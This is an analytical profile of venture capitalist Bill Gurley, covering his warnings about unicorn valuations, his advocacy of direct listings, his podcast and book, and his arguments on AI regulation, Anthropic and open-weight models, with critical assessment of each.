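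His next warnings came during a boom. In February 2015, Gurley told investors that private funding rounds of more than $100 million were very different from an IPO. A company going public has to publish audited accounts and answer questions about them, while a private one might show investors little more than a slide deck. At the South by Southwest festival that March, he said he expected to see some dead unicorns that year. A unicorn is a private company valued at $1 billion or more. Several well-known start-ups failed or shrank in 2015, and in October the *Wall Street Journal* exposed the blood-testing company Theranos. But by the counts Gurley later cited, the number of unicorns rose from just over 80 to 229 in about a year.

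*On the Road to Recap* (Gurley, 2016), published on 21 April 2016, gave the fullest warning. It described how a company that looks successful can get into trouble. The company has raised money at ever higher valuations and spends it quickly, so it soon needs more. Investors have become nervous and will pay only a lower price. The founder fears that a lower valuation will drive staff away, and the existing investors have already reported the higher one to their own backers. Both therefore have a reason to accept what Gurley called a "dirty" term sheet, an offer that keeps the headline valuation but protects the new investor in the small print.

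Suppose an investor pays $100 million for 10 percent of a company, valuing it at $1 billion, and gets the right to receive $200 million before anyone else is paid. If the company later sells for $300 million, the investor receives $200 million and the holders of the other 90 percent share the remaining $100 million. Such terms also deter the next investor, so the company may run out of money. Gurley advised founders to accept a lower valuation, live on the cash they had, or go public.

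He had evidence that the market was turning. No venture-backed technology company had gone public in the first quarter of 2016, and some fast-growing software companies that had traded at ten or more times revenue had fallen to between four and seven times. In July, *Uber and Snapchat Are Making Bill Gurley's Unicorn Fears Come True* (Wieczner, 2016) argued that events were supporting his view.

They supported his view only briefly. Quartz's *Silicon Valley’s unicorn fantasy is collapsing in on itself* noted that American venture firms had raised about $13 billion in that first quarter, and SoftBank and other large investors soon added much more. Start-up funding reached a record in 2021, so an investor who stopped investing in April 2016 would have missed five years of rising prices.

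Then interest rates rose, and from 2022 much of what Gurley had described happened. Companies laid off staff and raised money at lower valuations, and very few went public. In January 2023 the investor Howard Lindzon recommended Gurley's essay, saying it had been five years early and blaming the Federal Reserve for the delay. Funding fell again that year, before investors' enthusiasm for AI started another boom. Gurley warned about that boom in 2025.

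Gurley understood why these companies were fragile, and he wrote that a sharp rise in the cost of capital would be the healthiest thing for the industry. In 2016 he gave no date for a fall, but he told new investors that it was already "the fourteenth inning" of a game that normally lasts nine. He is unlikely to have expected the boom to last another five years, and he did not foresee how much more money would arrive.

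### The campaign for direct listings

Gurley recommended going public as one way out, but he thought the conventional IPO cheated the company. If a company sells 10 million shares at $20 and they open at $30, it has raised $200 million for shares worth $300 million at the opening price. The buyers, whom the banks chose, gain the $100 million difference.

*Going Public Circa 2020; Door #3* (Gurley, 2020) put average IPO underpricing that year at 31 percent, on top of fees of about 7 percent. Gurley objected that the bank sets the price by hand and then decides who may buy, usually favoring its best clients. He wrote that banks tell companies that nearly every investor they meet should place an order, and that orders should reach 30 times the number of shares for sale. A seller can expect that much demand only if the price is too low. The bank also represents both sides, and it will keep doing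 business with the large investors long after the company has gone public.

A direct listing skips the sale of shares through a bank. Existing shareholders offer their shares on the exchange, anyone with a brokerage account can bid, and trading opens at the price that matches supply with demand. Spotify went public this way in 2018 and Slack in 2019. In June 2019 Gurley urged his more than 400,000 Twitter followers to call Morgan Stanley and Citadel Securities about direct listings, according to Citadel Securities' *One of Wall Streets Most Lucrative Business Is at Risk* (2020). That fall he and Michael Moritz of Sequoia brought founders and venture capitalists together to promote the idea.

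BloombergQuint's *Direct Listings?* suggested that Uber's disappointing IPO may have finally moved Gurley to act, though it acknowledged that he had complained about IPOs for years. Uber's shares fell on the first day, however, so underpricing was not its problem. Venture capitalists also have their own interest in direct listings. Gurley wrote that they avoid selling in an IPO because of the discount and would be more willing to sell in a direct listing.

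One reason banks set a low price is that cheaper shares take less marketing, according to the finance professor Jay Ritter, whom IE Financial Talks cites. That explains the discount but doesn't justify it. A better defense is that investors who commit money before trading starts are taking a risk and want a discount for it. The opening price can also mislead, as it did with Amazon, because only a small part of the company is trading. And the cost may be small relative to the company's value. If the 10 million shares in the example are a tenth of the total, the $100 million is about 3 percent of a company worth $3 billion. These arguments support a modest discount, but not one as large as that of the software company nCino, whose shares nearly tripled on their first day of trading in 2020.

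A more practical drawback of direct listings in 2019 was that the company could not sell new shares. Slack had more than $800 million and did not need to (Fortune, 2019). In his 2020 post, Gurley recommended that companies that did need money merge with a SPAC, a listed shell company with cash to invest. SPACs made up about half of that year's 494 IPOs, according to *SPACs and Direct Listings*. Nextdoor merged with a SPAC in 2021. The later fall in its shares hurt the people who bought them, but Gurley had been weighing the cost to the companies that sold shares.

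In December 2020 the SEC approved a New York Stock Exchange rule that let companies raise money in a direct listing. Business Insider reported that Gurley had predicted direct listings would become the standard way for companies of every size to go public, but this has not happened. Airbnb, which Fortune had said might choose a direct listing, held an IPO that same month, and its shares more than doubled on the first day.

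Few companies, if any, have used the new rule. When the games company Roblox and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase listed directly in 2021, their listings included only existing shares, and Roblox had raised $520 million privately two months earlier. A company that needs cash usually wants to know how much it will get. In an ordinary IPO the banks commit to buying the shares at an agreed price, but in a direct listing the company doesn't know how much it will raise until the shares sell.

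## After new investments: BG2, a book and AI policy

Gurley chose not to take part in Benchmark's tenth fund, raised in 2020. He would not pick its investments or share in its fees and profits, but he remained a partner in the earlier funds, whose companies still needed directors. Mathews reported that in May 2023 Gurley held ten board seats, only one fewer than a decade before, and still went to Benchmark's meetings. The companies were taking more of his time than usual because start-ups were having a hard year.

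Gurley stopped making new investments only a year after Uber's IPO. Apart from Benchmark's equal split, he had personal reasons. He thought some venture capitalists had "hung around too long", and he credited Steve Martin's memoir *Born Standing Up* with helping him decide. As Gurley retells it, Martin saw the top row empty for the first time at a Las Vegas show and gave up stand-up the next day.

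His X profile still read "VC @benchmark" in July 2026 but had changed to "Former VC @benchmark" by late November. The new wording does not show whether he has left his remaining boards, and departing partners usually keep a share of the profits from older funds.

### BG2 and the AI boom

In early 2024 Gurley started the podcast BG2 with Brad Gerstner, founder of the investment firm Altimeter Capital. The name comes from the initials the two men share. About every two weeks they talked at length about technology companies, share prices, AI and government policy, sometimes with a guest such as Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Both hosts had money in the industry they discussed. Altimeter, for example, had invested in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

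In the episode of 14 October 2025, Gurley discussed stepping back to work on a book. He also questioned the circular deals that were helping to fund AI, in which a supplier invests in its own customer. Suppose a chipmaker puts $10 billion into an AI company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although the cash was originally its own. The investment is sensible if the AI company finds enough paying customers. Otherwise, the sales stop when the investing stops, and anyone who valued the chipmaker on those sales has paid too much. A few weeks before the episode, the chipmaker Nvidia had announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which was to fill new data centers with Nvidia's chips.

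According to the description of The Puck's *Episode 112* (2026), a podcast interview from February, Gurley considers AI both a real revolution and a speculative excess, and thinks five-year AI forecasts may lead companies to stumble. In May he discussed the work of the economist Carlota Perez with the podcaster Tom Bilyeu. Perez argues that major technologies such as railways attract a speculative boom and a crash before they spread through the economy. An investor who accepts this theory can believe in a technology and still distrust its price. But the theory is hard to prove wrong without a date or a price, as were Gurley's warnings about start-ups in 2016.

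The evidence since then is mixed. Customers were clearly buying AI, but some may yet decide that they bought too much. In May 2026 Gurley was a guest on the All-In podcast episode *Pope vs AI, Anthropic's Digital God, AI Job Loss Narrative Flips*, with the investors David Sacks, Chamath Palihapitiya and Jason Calacanis. Sacks described the AI company Anthropic as growing about tenfold a year, and circular deals alone can hardly explain such growth. Palihapitiya repeated a secondhand story that one of the largest American companies had spent $200 million on AI in about six months with little to show for it.

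Gerstner has carried on with the podcast. In October 2026 he was hosting it with Clark Tang, a colleague at Altimeter.

### Runnin' Down a Dream

The book, *Runnin' Down a Dream* (2026), grew out of a speech Gurley gave in 2019 about finding a job you love. It profiles people who found one, and its second chapter is about learning throughout a career. Gurley argues that people who are fascinated by their work keep studying it without forcing themselves, while many students are so worn out by school that they stop learning when they graduate. He has also started a fellowship that gives $5,000 grants to people who need help pursuing a career they love.

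He began the book before AI became a common worry for people choosing a career, but he now applies its advice to automation. On All-In, he cited a Gallup poll in which 59 percent of workers were more or less indifferent to their jobs. He said such people are unlikely to experiment with new tools, which leaves them exposed. His advice is to become "the most AI enabled version of yourself you can be". He was blunter in 2023, when he told Mathews that programmers who ignored AI coding tools were probably writing their own death certificates.

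This advice is sensible for one person but works less well for a whole profession. Gurley said that the most AI-savvy person among their peers in marketing, law or accounting is "golden", but only a few people can be ahead of their peers. If a firm needs half as many accountants, the enthusiasts may keep their jobs, but the other half will still lose theirs. Sacks expected the advantage to be temporary, because everyone would eventually learn the tools. Gurley thought it would last for a while, since people who start early keep improving. The book's method also has a weakness, because profiles of people who followed a passion and succeeded cannot show how many others followed one and failed.

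### "2,851 Miles"

Gurley's best-known statement on policy is "2,851 Miles", a talk he gave at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles in September 2023 and named after the distance between Silicon Valley and Washington. *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he had the audience shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" He took his main claim from the economist George Stigler, who wrote that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. This is known as regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they govern instead of the public. A large company can also spread the cost of lawyers and compliance over far more revenue than a start-up can.

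His first case came from Benchmark's investment in Tropos Networks, whose wireless equipment could cover a city center with Wi-Fi. Gurley said hundreds of mayors were interested in offering the service free until Verizon and Comcast used their lobbyists to push protective bills through the Pennsylvania legislature. Other states then passed similar rules. The lobbying does not fully explain why city Wi-Fi failed. Philadelphia won an exemption and built its network with Tropos equipment, but EarthLink, the internet provider that ran it, signed up too few customers and pulled out in 2008.

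The other cases concerned telephone service, health records and Covid tests. Congress passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996 to open local phone service to competition, but many of the new competitors went bankrupt within a few years, and the old regional phone companies merged into a few large ones. In 2009 Congress began paying doctors and hospitals to adopt electronic health records, which brought established software suppliers a lot of business. During the pandemic, American regulators at first authorized only a few rapid antigen tests for home use, while Germany allowed dozens of brands, which shoppers could buy for about a euro.

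These cases show that rules can protect incumbents in several ways, including subsidies and slow approvals. They do not show how often this happens, because Gurley chose them to make his point. A fair test would also count rules that an industry opposed but failed to stop, such as the 2003 settlement that made banks separate their analysts from their bankers.

Gurley then turned to AI. He showed a headline about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urging the Senate to regulate the technology, and said the leading companies were spreading a negative message about open-source models because those models were their biggest threat. Altman had told the senators that he did not want to slow small start-ups or open-source projects, though they would still have to follow some rules. Gurley's suspicion finds more support in a comment that year by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that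 competition was, for the time being, a more important reason than safety for keeping the company's models closed. Sutskever also said that releasing very powerful models openly would be unwise because people could do great harm with them.

As a remedy, Gurley proposed making political donations public the moment the money arrives. He closed by saying that Silicon Valley had succeeded because it was so far from Washington.

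The entrepreneur and teacher Steve Blank objected to that last line. In *Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong*, he wrote that start-ups in medicine, transport or finance cannot stay away from government. He said they have to find out who makes the rules and who influences those people, and need a plan for dealing with them from the first day. He advised founders to choose investors who know how to do this over investors who hope regulators will leave them alone. Blank cited Uber as one of the companies that had beaten entrenched rivals in regulated markets, and also listed it among the large technology companies that together spent $124 million on lobbying and campaign contributions in the 2020 election.

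Gurley and Blank disagree less than Blank's title suggests. Blank accepted that regulatory capture stifles innovation, and he suspected that the leading AI companies had gone to Congress to lock in their lead. He was advising founders, while Gurley was mostly talking about what governments should do. But Uber complicates Gurley's argument, because it defied local regulators and then lobbied for new rules while he was on its board.

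### Two theories about Anthropic

By 2026 Gurley's main target was Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and often warns about the dangers of AI. On All-In, he said he had never seen a company lead its field and also be the field's most outspoken critic. His first explanation was regulatory capture. He argued that Anthropic wanted rules that would hold back its competitors, and that its lobbying in the states had brought it close to getting them. He thought state legislators were receptive because many of them regretted not having regulated social media.

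After a month of reading about Anthropic, Gurley added a theory he called the Dr. Frankenstein theory. He said some people in AI believe they have a duty to build a species superior to humans, and he thought Anthropic saw itself as "midwifing a deity". His main written evidence was *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about what might go well with powerful AI. Gurley quoted a passage about a future economy in which AI systems give people resources based on what the systems think makes sense to reward.

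That passage is in the essay, but Gurley left out its context. Amodei was listing ways people might support themselves if AI could do nearly all work. He wrote that the AI systems' judgments would ultimately derive from human values and warned that every option he listed had many possible problems. The essay is fair evidence that Amodei takes such a future seriously, but does not show that he wants AI to rule people.

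The two theories also conflict. If Anthropic's leaders really think they are building something close to a god, their warnings are probably sincere, and Gurley no longer needs a hidden commercial motive to explain them. Sacks raised this problem and suggested that people who sincerely believe they are the only careful developers may want to stop everyone else, which would leave them in control of the market. That is possible, but then the content of a proposed rule is better evidence of whom it would favor than anyone's motive for supporting it. A costly license for every developer would favor large companies, while a duty that applies only to the biggest developers would fall mainly on Anthropic and its closest rivals.

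In the same conversation, Gurley attacked Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which called for regulation. The pope had compared the document to Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on industrial labor. Gurley replied that since 1891 the working week had fallen from more than 60 hours to 34, American child labor from 18 percent to zero, and workplace deaths by a factor of 40. He credited technology, innovation and capitalism, and said Leo XIII had been "precisely wrong".

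These are weak examples for an argument against regulation. Higher productivity made shorter hours affordable, but unions and laws contributed a lot to all three changes. In the United States, the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 restricted child labor and required overtime pay for long workweeks. Leo XIII had defended private property and asked for limits on working hours and on factory work by children.

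### Open-weight models

Gurley thinks open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run, are the best protection against one or two companies controlling AI. Businesses can run them on their own machines, and a company that charges too much for a closed model will lose customers to them. In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* put the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones and found them considerably cheaper.

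Gurley also wants more free, shared standards for connecting models to other software, so that customers can easily switch models. He compared them to Kubernetes, a free system for running software across many machines, which he said Google gave away to make it easier for customers to leave Amazon's cloud service. He mentioned the Model Context Protocol as a similar standard for AI. Anthropic created that protocol and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, which is some evidence against the idea that the company only wants to shut out competition.

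On All-In, Sacks predicted that the campaign for AI safety rules would lead to an attempt to ban open-weight models. Gurley agreed completely and said he had made the same argument in a post for the P3 Institute, which he called "my new institute". He argued that if the United States banned these models, the rest of the world would end up using Chinese ones.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model. The Trump administration was considering trade block-lists, security warnings and an executive order, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*. Gurley argued in the *Washington Post* that month that the government should treat open-weight models as competition. Albergotti (2026), in *AI is just software*, contrasted Gurley's view that "we need to let the free market work" with that of Dean Ball of OpenAI, who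 was urging the White House to stop American companies from using Kimi K3. Mozilla reported that by September Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

Gurley and Sacks were right that a ban would come up, and a leading AI company did lobby for restrictions on a competitor. But officials were also accusing Chinese companies of stealing American technology, a complaint that has little to do with safeguards. In the same weeks, a major American AI company resumed releasing open weights, so the leading companies were not all on one side.

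The strongest argument against Gurley's position concerns safety. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse, cut off a user and fix a flaw for everyone at once. It can't do any of this with a model that people have downloaded. Users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, often at little cost. The developer cannot recall the copies, so releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be an irreversible mistake.

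Defenders of open models often reply that people get around the safeguards on closed models too. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) answered that imperfect safeguards are better than none, and that it matters whether a company is liable for the harm.

Gurley did not answer this argument on All-In. Sacks described talk of removable safeguards as groundwork for a ban, and Gurley agreed without discussing whether the danger was real, which it could be even if a company had a selfish reason to point it out.

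His point about China answers part of the argument, because an American ban would not delete a Chinese model, and criminals could still download it. Albergotti reasonably concluded that countries should strengthen their defenses against cyberattacks and biological weapons. But the point about China is a much stronger argument against banning the use of open models than against asking American developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before they release its weights, and supporting competition does not require skipping that test.

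### What Gurley stands to gain

Investors have their own financial interest in cheap models, because start-ups that build products on AI pay for every use of a model. Lower prices raise those start-ups' profits and the value of their investors' shares. Gurley told the technology newsletter Newcomer in June 2026: "Anyone not at the model layer wants this to happen." Mollman had made a similar point about venture capitalists in 2023.

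How much Gurley himself would gain depends largely on which Benchmark fund made each investment. The clearest case is Cerebras, which makes AI chips and sells computing time for running open-weight models. Benchmark first invested in it in 2016, when Gurley was a full partner, so he very probably has a share in that stake. In 2023 Benchmark backed LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, and in 2024 it backed Sierra, which makes customer-service agents. Those investments probably came from the tenth fund or a later one, in which case Gurley has no share in them through Benchmark. He also told Mathews in 2023 that he was buying public stocks, which may include AI companies.

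Gurley treats Anthropic's commercial interest in regulation as a reason to doubt its warnings. By the same standard, his listeners should consider his own investments, though these don't make his case for open models wrong.
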